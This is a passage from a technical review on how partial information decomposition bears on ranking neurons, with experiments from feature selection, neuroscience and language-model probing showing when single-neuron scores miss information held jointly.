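N2 has no unique information because anyone who can read N1 can reproduce N2's firing rates by reporting "on" whenever N1 is on and, when N1 is off, reporting "on" at random with probability 1/94. This gives "on" for every positive and for 6 in 99 negatives, the same rates as N2. Someone who can read only one neuron therefore never needs to prefer N2. All of N2's 0.039 bits are shared with N1, which has another 0.002 bits of unique information. The pair carries 0.081 bits, so the remaining 0.039 are synergistic.

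The balance of almost zero hides both the 0.039 bits of shared information and the 0.039 bits of synergy.

The first two rows also show that a neuron can be worth keeping even if it shares much of its information with another. The copy and N2 share nearly the same amount of information with N1, and only the synergistic part distinguishes them. Under BROJA, the shared and unique parts of any pair depend only on each neuron's own relationship to the label, so whether two neurons' errors coincide affects only the synergistic part. A method that penalized shared information as BROJA defines it would penalize N2 almost as heavily as the copy.

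Synergy covers more than codes like the exclusive-or. Two neurons with identical scores and independent noise, each carrying 0.49 bits, had a joint error rate half that of either one. Both measures treat all 0.49 bits as shared, and the pair carries 0.72 bits, so the benefit of averaging out noise counts as 0.24 bits of synergy. A linear probe can exploit this kind of synergy, as it can for N1 and N2 or for a suppressor neuron, but not the exclusive-or kind. The amount of synergy therefore does not show whether a nonlinear classifier is needed.

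### Forward selection by conditional mutual information

Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, use the decomposition to define a feature's relevance as its unique plus its synergistic information, given the features already chosen. This is the conditional mutual information, I(Y;B|S), where S is the chosen set. Their search works as follows:

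1. Estimate I(Y;B|S) for every remaining feature B and take the feature with the highest value.
2. Shuffle the data to break any link with the label, estimate the same quantity for every remaining feature, and record the highest value. Repeat this many times.
3. Add the feature only if its real value exceeds at least 95% of the recorded maxima. Otherwise, stop adding features.
4. Find the weakest feature in the final set, given all the others, and remove it if its contribution is no longer significant. Repeat until the weakest feature passes the test.

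Step 3 compares against the maximum because the best of many useless features will look good by chance. Step 4 removes one feature at a time to avoid losing redundant information. If the set contains two copies of the same information, removing one makes the other indispensable, so the search keeps it.

The greedy search with the Gaussian probe also looks for the highest I(Y;B|S). Wollstadt and colleagues avoid the probe's assumption of normal distributions with a nearest-neighbour estimate for continuous data, and they use a test to decide how many features to keep. Their search never computes the four parts of the decomposition, which they calculated separately with the BROJA measure to explain why it chose particular features.

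mRMR's overlap term can overstate redundancy, but as Wollstadt and colleagues point out, it can also miss redundancy altogether. Suppose two independent neurons are each on half the time and the label is positive only when both are on. Their overlap is zero, but they share 0.31 bits about the label under BROJA, since either neuron being off rules out a positive. Each still adds half a bit to the other, so leaving one out would be a mistake.

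### Tests on constructed data

Wollstadt and colleagues begin with a small example in which the search should choose pure noise. The target is the sine of a random signal, with a little noise added. One candidate, X₁, measures the signal but also contains a second noise source, η, scaled by a tenth. X₂ is another noisy measurement of the signal. The last candidate is η itself.

At the first step, X₁ scores highest, X₂ is also significant, and η is not, so a univariate top-2 list would contain X₁ and X₂. Once X₁ is in the set, X₂ adds no significant information, but η does, because subtracting a tenth of η from X₁ recovers the signal exactly. The search therefore selects X₁ and η, then stops. η is a suppressor, and its contribution in the decomposition is almost entirely synergistic.

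They also used three standard regression problems, the Friedman models, with irrelevant features added. In the first of these, five independent inputs determine the target:

Y = 10 sin(πX₁X₂) + 20(X₃ − 0.5)² + 10X₄ + 5X₅ + noise

Using 1,000 examples per run and 100 runs, they compared conditional with ordinary mutual information, keeping the rest of the procedure the same:

| Model | Relevant features found, conditional | Relevant features found, ordinary | Irrelevant features chosen, conditional | Irrelevant features chosen, ordinary |
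|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman I | 100% | 81% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Friedman II | 50.5% | 56.8% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Friedman III | 3.5% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.5% |

In model I, ordinary mutual information mostly missed X₃ and X₅, whose effects are small compared with the variation caused by the other inputs. Conditioning on a strong input such as X₄ removes the variation that input causes in the target and makes the weaker effects easier to detect.

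Two established methods did poorly on the same features. Least angle regression (LARS), which builds sparse linear models, rated X₃ no higher than the irrelevant inputs because the target depends on X₃ through a symmetric U-shaped curve, which makes their linear correlation zero. Random forests, which average many decision trees, gave X₃ a small but visible importance and eventually found all five relevant inputs. Both methods needed the number of features to be set in advance, and when it was set to seven, they filled the extra places with irrelevant features.

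In model II, the features that the conditional criterion missed hardly matter. The search kept only X₂ and X₃, whose product can reach about 1,760, whereas X₁ never exceeds 100. A nearest-neighbour predictor had a lower error with just those two inputs than with any other subset. In model III, the information was almost entirely synergistic, and neither criterion found a useful first feature. LARS and random forests found more of the relevant inputs there, but they also selected more irrelevant ones whenever they had to select more than three inputs.

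Wollstadt and colleagues conclude that neither criterion has a clear advantage across the Friedman models. The conditional criterion did much better on a problem designed to contain redundancy, in which seven time series drive the target and two others only repeat information from four of the seven. It selected 99.6% of the true drivers and 3% of the redundant series, while ordinary mutual information selected 54.7% and 7.5%.

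One experiment, based on Guyon and Elisseeff's examples, included the pair described above, whose features have identical scores and independent noise. The second feature halves the error rate, but its contribution reached significance in only some of the runs. The significance test thus guards well against useless features but can reject very useful ones. All of these experiments used synthetic data with few features, not neurons from a trained network.

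### When no single feature gives a start

Like the other greedy searches, this one begins by scoring neurons individually, so it cannot start from an exclusive-or pair. If no other neuron in the layer is useful, the search ends with an empty set. Adding informative but unrelated neurons does not help, because each member of the pair still adds no information to them. The search could find the pair if it admitted one member by mistake, but the significance test limits mistaken admissions to about 5% of searches at each step, and most of those would involve some other neuron.

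The problem also arises without exact parity. Wollstadt and colleagues sampled points from two nested spheres and labelled each point by its sphere, using its three coordinates as features. No coordinate alone carried significant information about the label, but each did once another was known, and each carried the most when both others were known. The information in a single coordinate cannot be exactly zero, since a point with a coordinate larger than the inner sphere's radius must lie on the outer sphere, but it was too small to detect. A forward search would therefore fail here too.

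Wollstadt and colleagues suggest starting from random sets of features, or adding features in pairs or larger groups, but note that both are practical only with few features. Among 10,000 neurons, a random set of 50 has about a 1% chance of including at least one member of a given pair. Each restart would also require estimating what a candidate adds to 50 other neurons, which takes far more data than estimating what it adds to one.

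Ordinary forward selection also needs a lot of data. With binned activations, once nearly every example has a unique combination of values, the chosen neurons appear to determine the label, and no other neuron can appear to add anything. Nearest-neighbour estimates degrade more slowly but still need large samples. On regression problems with 10 relevant features among 50, Wollstadt and colleagues' search found about half of the relevant features with 1,000 examples and nine out of ten with 50,000.

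### More than two sources

A full decomposition must account for every way in which groups of neurons can share information. With three neurons, for instance, one part is the information available either from the first alone or from the second and third together. The number of parts grows very quickly:

| Neurons | Parts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 8 | more than 5 × 10²² |

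The usual workaround is to use only two sources, the candidate neuron and the whole chosen set. This keeps the number of parts at four, although the chosen set still has many dimensions. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) first compresses the other variables into a small summary. One of the summaries it compares is the joint code of three variables selected by JMI.

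Activations are continuous, and several recent methods avoid binning them. In *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) estimate the BROJA parts for two sources with many dimensions each. They train invertible networks to make the sources and the target approximately normal, which makes the calculation much easier. Invertible transformations lose no information. However, the theory assumes a continuous target, and no invertible function can turn a yes-or-no label into a normal variable.

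*Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) gives formulas for many sources that need only the covariances. Its measure of total synergy compares the uncertainty that remains about the target given the actual sources with the uncertainty that remains given sources that have the same individual relationships to the target but are otherwise independent. Computing this measure for 300 sources took less than a second, while the tested methods for binned data exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds at between 4 and 15 sources.

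In one test by Lyu and colleagues, two of the five sources contained the same signal, one with noise added and the other with the same noise subtracted. The method assigned this pair more than ten times the synergy of any other pair. The method therefore suits a search for suppressors, which work by the same kind of cancellation. It would miss an exclusive-or, because the two neurons and the label are pairwise uncorrelated and the formulas use only covariances. Lyu and colleagues also cite a 2025 estimator by Chiara Barà and colleagues for continuous sources and a discrete target, the arrangement in most neuron rankings.

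### Searching pairs

The direct way to find an exclusive-or is to score every pair of neurons. Ten thousand neurons form about 50 million pairs. Gurnee and colleagues estimated mutual information for single neurons at roughly 0.03 seconds each. At that rate, scoring every pair once would take 18 days, and repeating this on 200 shuffled sets of labels would take about ten years.

A cruder score makes the search feasible. If a researcher records only whether each neuron is on or off, one matrix multiplication per class counts how often every pair fires together. Current hardware can do this for 10,000 neurons and a few thousand examples in seconds. This discards any information in how strongly a neuron fires, and the researcher has to choose a threshold for neurons that have no natural "off" state. Searching for three-bit parity would still take much more computation, because 10,000 neurons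 form about 167 billion triples.

Chance is then the main obstacle. Testing 50 million unrelated pairs at the 5% level would produce about 2.5 million false discoveries. With 1,000 examples and neurons that are on about half the time, the best of those pairs would appear to carry about 0.03 bits. A clean exclusive-or carries a full bit and would be easy to detect, but a pair carrying a few hundredths of a bit would be hard to distinguish from chance without many more examples. Comparing each pair with the maximum from shuffled labels, as Wollstadt and colleagues do for single features, would control the false discoveries but would miss such weak pairs.

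Shortlists reduce computation and the number of pairs that look informative by chance. Gurnee and colleagues' 1,024 candidates form about 524,000 pairs, while their top 50 form only 1,225. But either shortlist would probably exclude an exclusive-or pair. In a layer of 16,384 neurons, even a random shortlist of 1,024 would have only about a 1 in 256 chance of containing both members of a given pair. Ranking by single-neuron scores should do even worse, since both members would rank near the bottom.

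A compromise is to pair each of the top 50 neurons with every neuron in the layer. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, this means about 500,000 pairs, no more than a full search of the longer shortlist. This search can find a suppressor anywhere in the layer, as long as the neuron whose noise it cancels is in the top 50, as well as partners like N2 whose own scores are too low for the shortlist. Finding a pair in which neither neuron has a visible score would still require searching every pair in the layer.

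## Evidence of information held only jointly in trained networks and brains

Searching millions of neuron pairs is worthwhile only if neurons often hold information that scoring each neuron separately would miss. Neuroscientists have looked for such information the longest, because they have often ranked brain cells much as interpretability researchers rank neurons. They call a cell tuned if its average firing rate differs between two stimuli; otherwise, they call it untuned and often leave it out of the analysis.

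### Untuned cells in the brain

Levy et al. (2020) estimate that roughly 20% to 50% of the pyramidal neurons (the most common excitatory cells) in the mouse's primary visual cortex are untuned. They note that these cells may contribute through their correlations with other cells. An untuned cell would then work like a suppressor neuron, cancelling some of a tuned cell's noise.

One untuned cell usually can't cancel much, but many might. Suppose that while the stimulus stays the same, a tuned cell correlates at 0.1 with each of m untuned cells, which correlate with each other at c. The best weighted subtraction removes this share of the tuned cell's noise variance:

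0.01m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

A single untuned cell removes 1% of the noise variance. Fifty of them remove half of it if they are uncorrelated with each other (c = 0), but only 8.5% if they also correlate with each other at 0.1. How much untuned cells help therefore depends on correlations across the whole group.

*Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons* looked for such correlations in people holding items in memory. It paired cells tuned to a category with cells whose firing follows the interplay of slow and fast brain waves. In 162 pairs from the hippocampus and 892 from the amygdala, the two cells' spike counts tended to rise and fall together more than they did after the researchers shuffled the trials within each condition. This was also true when the second cell was not tuned to a category. Suppression needs such correlations, but they alone do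 not show how much a pair improves on the tuned cell.

Some cells look untuned only because they are scored by firing rate. *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* found that seemingly unresponsive cells in the auditory and frontal cortex of rats carry information in the intervals between their spikes. Decoding generally improved with groups of two to eight cells, but the decoder computed each cell's evidence separately before combining it. A univariate ranking based on spike timing could have found these cells, so they are not evidence of synergy.

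### Ranked and jointly chosen cells in monkeys

*Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles* (Leavitt and colleagues, 2017) gives more direct evidence. The researchers recorded groups of cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex while monkeys remembered a location, then searched for small groups from which a linear decoder could read that location. The best groups often included cells that were poorly selective for the location but improved decoding through their correlations with the others.

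Backen, Treue and Martinez-Trujillo (2018), in *Encoding of Spatial Attention by Primate Prefrontal Cortex Neuronal Ensembles*, compared a univariate ranking with greedy forward selection. They recorded 1,081 units (spike trains, each attributed to one or a few cells) from two monkeys over nine sessions. Each monkey saw two patches of moving dots, used their colours to determine which one to attend to, and waited for that patch's motion to change. The researchers used a linear classifier to identify the attended side, and separately the direction of motion, from half a second of activity during which the two patches looked the same.

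The ranking scored each unit by its individual accuracy, and the greedy search began with the same top unit as the ranking. With either method, fewer than 60 units decoded much better than any single unit, and the greedy search needed fewer units to reach similar accuracy. The best groups did not necessarily consist of the best single units.

The two methods also differed in their highest accuracy, with a p-value of 0.0039 for both attended side and direction. With nine sessions, the test can give that value only if the same method, presumably the greedy one, did better in every session. But the greedy search tried dozens of candidate units at each step and chose among them by accuracy on the same trials used for the final score, so some of its lead may be luck. For one of the two monkeys, neither method could decode the attended side better than chance.

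To test the role of correlations, Backen and her co-authors shuffled trials within each condition, which removes the noise that units share. For the attended side in the other monkey, shuffling significantly changed the accuracy of the greedy groups at some sizes, but not the accuracy of the ranked groups. The two procedures therefore seem to have selected groups with different correlations, as expected if only the greedy procedure takes correlations into account.

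### Mixed selectivity

Many prefrontal cells respond to combinations of variables, a property called mixed selectivity. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term to Rigotti and colleagues. Mixed selectivity matters most when it is nonlinear, as in a cell that fires for red squares but not for other red objects or other squares.

*Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes the original experiment, which recorded prefrontal cells while monkeys performed a memory task. Nonlinear mixing raised the dimensionality of the population's responses, which is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe them. The number of ways a linear classifier can divide the conditions grows exponentially with dimensionality.

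Suppose cells A and B each follow one of two variables, and cell C fires only when both are on. A linear probe can read the exclusive-or of the two variables from all three cells, because C supplies the product it needs. C carries 0.31 bits about this label, because the label is always 0 when C fires, but A and B each score zero. A univariate ranking would therefore select C and miss A and B, although C alone leaves an error of 25% and adding both other cells reduces it to zero. A greedy search guided by accuracy would also stop at C, since adding only A or only B leaves the error at 25%. Mixed selectivity can thus make an exclusive-or available to a linear probe even when a univariate ranking misses some of the cells the probe needs.

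Brains may mix variables even when no task requires it. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes make information more reliable and efficient regardless of the decoder. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* adds that mixed codes let a population of neurons represent several variables with little interference. Both are reasons to expect mixed cells in many places, but neither shows how often a univariate ranking would miss an important one.

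### Exclusive-ors that a linear probe can read

Language models also make some exclusive-ors linearly readable, including ones with no obvious use. A 2024 experiment tested this in LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, using 3,000 true and false statements about which country a city is in. Half contained the word "not", and each began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes read the model's 5,120-coordinate activation vector at layer 14, at the full stop ending each statement.

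An experimenter trained linear probes on a network's activations to detect whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". A probe that can detect only whether at least one of them is present would score 75% on this task. Probes for this and other exclusive-ors had perfect or near-perfect accuracy, even for meaningless pairs such as "true" and "banana". The experimenter also split the statements into negated and unnegated groups and subtracted each group's average activation from its members. After this, no linear probe could detect "not", but probes could still detect its exclusive-or with "Alice".

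A control experiment counts against the explanation that a large network produces such directions by chance. After the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but did no better than 75% on their exclusive-or. The experimenter leaned towards the explanation that the model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with "both are present", and a probe adds them up. Others suggested that the model represents one feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both rely on the same attention heads. Early layers might also compute many combinations before it is clear which ones later layers will need.

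In small networks with random weights, exclusive-ors became linearly readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Redundancy may therefore help make them linearly readable.

The effect does not always appear. A preliminary attempt with another language model combined "Alice" with the sentiment of product reviews. Probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each feature but reached at most 75% on their exclusive-or. In Pythia-70M, probes exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

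A linear probe gains nothing from neurons whose mean differences are all zero, as the constructed exclusive-or showed. If a linear probe can decode a label, then at least one neuron must have a nonzero mean difference, so a univariate ranking can detect the label too.

Information spread across many neurons may be only faintly visible in any one of them. Suppose a probe on all 5,120 coordinates misclassifies 1% of examples, and the coordinates contribute equally with independent noise. The class means then differ by only 0.065 standard deviations on each coordinate, and a classifier using one coordinate alone misclassifies 48.7% of examples. With 3,000 examples, this difference is less than twice its standard error, so any top-k list would be largely arbitrary even though the full probe works well.

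The LLaMA result therefore makes synergy less of a concern for labels that are exclusive-ors of features the model already represents. It provides little evidence about whether two neurons that each score zero jointly encode an ordinary concept such as French, because the experiment varied the labels and did not search for such pairs.

The number of combinations a model can expose in this way is also limited. With n independent on-off features, making the exclusive-or of every subset linearly readable takes at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. A vector of 5,120 coordinates is too small to do this for 25 features, so a linear probe cannot read some of their combinations.

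Readable exclusive-ors can cause the opposite problem by pushing the wrong neurons up a ranking. If every statement in a truth dataset is about geography, a neuron that tracks "either true or about geography, but not both" separates true from false statements as well as a truth neuron does, but with the opposite sign. On other topics, its sign would match the truth neuron's. In the LLaMA experiment, a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice:" also worked on statements beginning with "Bob:", but transfer from unnegated to negated statements was worse. Activations varied less along the exclusive-or direction than along the directions for "Alice" and "not", which may be why probes often generalize anyway.

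### Synergy between attention heads

Direct measurements of synergy in language models have mostly used units larger than neurons. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applied integrated information decomposition, which extends PID to activity over time, to several models including Gemma 3 4B. This method breaks down the information that two units' past activity provides about their later activity. The units were attention heads, except in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they were experts, the small feed-forward blocks to which the model routes tokens.

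The study recorded the heads on prompts from six kinds of cognitive task and averaged synergy and redundancy for every pair over time and prompts. It then ranked the heads by synergy and redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other. The middle layers were the most synergistic by this measure. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), this pattern is absent from randomly initialized networks, and removing synergistic heads harms performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones.

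These results are good evidence that training produces synergy and that models use the heads involved. They do not show that rankings for concepts miss information, because the target was the heads' own later activity rather than a concept label. Subtracting ranks gives only a relative order, so some heads would rank highest even if synergy were small everywhere. A head with one strongly synergistic partner could rank low, because its score depends on its relations with all the other heads.

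### How many neurons a piece of information requires

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, came closer to the ranking problem by using single neurons as the sources and the class label as the target. They computed a full PID for layers of five neurons. For each part of the decomposition, they took m, the smallest number of neurons that reveals it, and averaged:

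C = Σ (information in the part × m) / total information

If C is 1, single neurons can supply all the information, though different neurons may supply different pieces. C is 1.89 for an exclusive-or of two neurons with eight activation levels each, and 2.83 for three-bit parity. Both values are slightly below the maximum because the redundancy measure used is based on the possibilities that several neurons rule out in common.

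The choice of measure matters in less extreme cases too. In the earlier example, one neuron encodes a text's language, another encodes its formality, and the label identifies both. Ehrlich and colleagues' measure gives C = 1.21 for this case, while BROJA would give 1 and I_min would give 1.5. A value of C slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence that single-neuron scores miss information.

The experiments used small networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR10 images. The networks rounded each activation in the analysed layers to a few levels, usually eight, to keep the information finite and well defined. In 20 runs on MNIST, C fell during training and was lower in later layers. In the last layers of the CIFAR10 network, it rose slightly at first and ended close to 1. Training thus seems to make label information available from single neurons, which is reassuring for anyone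 who ranks neurons by the labels a network was trained to predict.

This reassuring result may not extend to other concepts. Language models are not trained to output whether a text is in French, and their early and middle layers are thousands of neurons wide. C also depended on the images used, and late in training it was higher on test images than on training images. When Ehrlich and colleagues assigned the digit labels at random, so that the network could only memorize them, C peaked as training accuracy rose and remained much higher on test images. An older measure of how many neurons must be read together did not fall consistently from layer to layer.

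Wider layers can't be analyzed this way because the number of parts grows too quickly. One workaround is to merge neurons into groups and treat each group as a single source. If every group has d neurons, the true C lies between the grouped value and d times that value. With 5,120 neurons merged into five equal groups, the true C could therefore be up to 1,024 times the grouped value.

The other workaround, analysing a few neurons at a time, can miss synergy among larger groups. It can also count information as synergistic when a neuron outside the sample carries it alone. This second error also matters for pair searches, because someone who only wants to detect a concept loses nothing by missing an exclusive-or pair if a third neuron already supplies the same information.

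### Single scores compared with the whole layer

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid both the choice of measure and the explosion in the number of parts. They divide two sums by the information I(X;Y) that all the neurons together carry about the target:

r = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y)  
v = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | all other neurons) / I(X;Y)

The sum in r adds up exactly the scores that a mutual information ranking uses. The sum in v adds up what each neuron contributes once all the others are known. If the parts of the decomposition are non-negative, r above 1 proves that some information is redundant and r below 1 proves that some is synergistic. Below ½, more than half of the information is unavailable from any single neuron. Applied to earlier examples, the two quantities are:

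| Neurons | r | v |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron and exact copy | 2 | 0 |
| Useful neuron and suppressor | 0.49 | 1.51 |
| Exclusive-or pair | 0 | 2 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ from Correlated XOR | 0 | 1 |
| N1 and N2 | about 1 | about 1 |

In the last row, the synergy and the shared information of N1 and N2 cancel out, as they did in the balance.

Gutknecht and colleagues measured r and v in a digit classifier with three hidden layers of five neurons each, using the digit as the target. The first hidden layer had lower r and higher v than the two deeper ones, and v fell during training in every layer and run. Redundancy about the digit was therefore higher in the deeper layers, which is consistent with the fall in C that Ehrlich and colleagues found in similar networks.

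They then set each neuron to zero in turn. A neuron's contribution to v predicted the resulting loss of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across the three layers. The size of its weights and other common measures of importance mostly did not predict it. They also trained networks while silencing one random neuron of a layer on each pass. This cut that layer's v about a hundredfold, and deleting one of its neurons then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8% to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. Of all these measurements, this one bears most directly on locating concepts, because it connects what a neuron adds to the others with the accuracy lost when it is removed.

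Their larger applications bear less directly on that problem. In a network trained to compress and reconstruct photographs of faces, v was practically zero in layers of up to 2,048 units. But the target was the whole image, and 2,047 activations will almost always identify one image in a training set, whatever the network has learned. In brain recordings from 54 adults, the sources were whole regions and the target was another region's activity. There r averaged 2.88 and v 0.55, so the information flowing into a region from the other 61 was mostly redundant.

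Computing r for a concept across a full language model layer would probably reveal only redundancy. If 1,000 neurons each carry 0.01 bits about a yes-or-no label, their scores add up to 10 bits, while the label holds at most 1 bit. r is then at least 10, whether or not the layer also contains an exclusive-or pair. Small groups of neurons would be more informative, provided researchers don't select the neurons by their individual scores.
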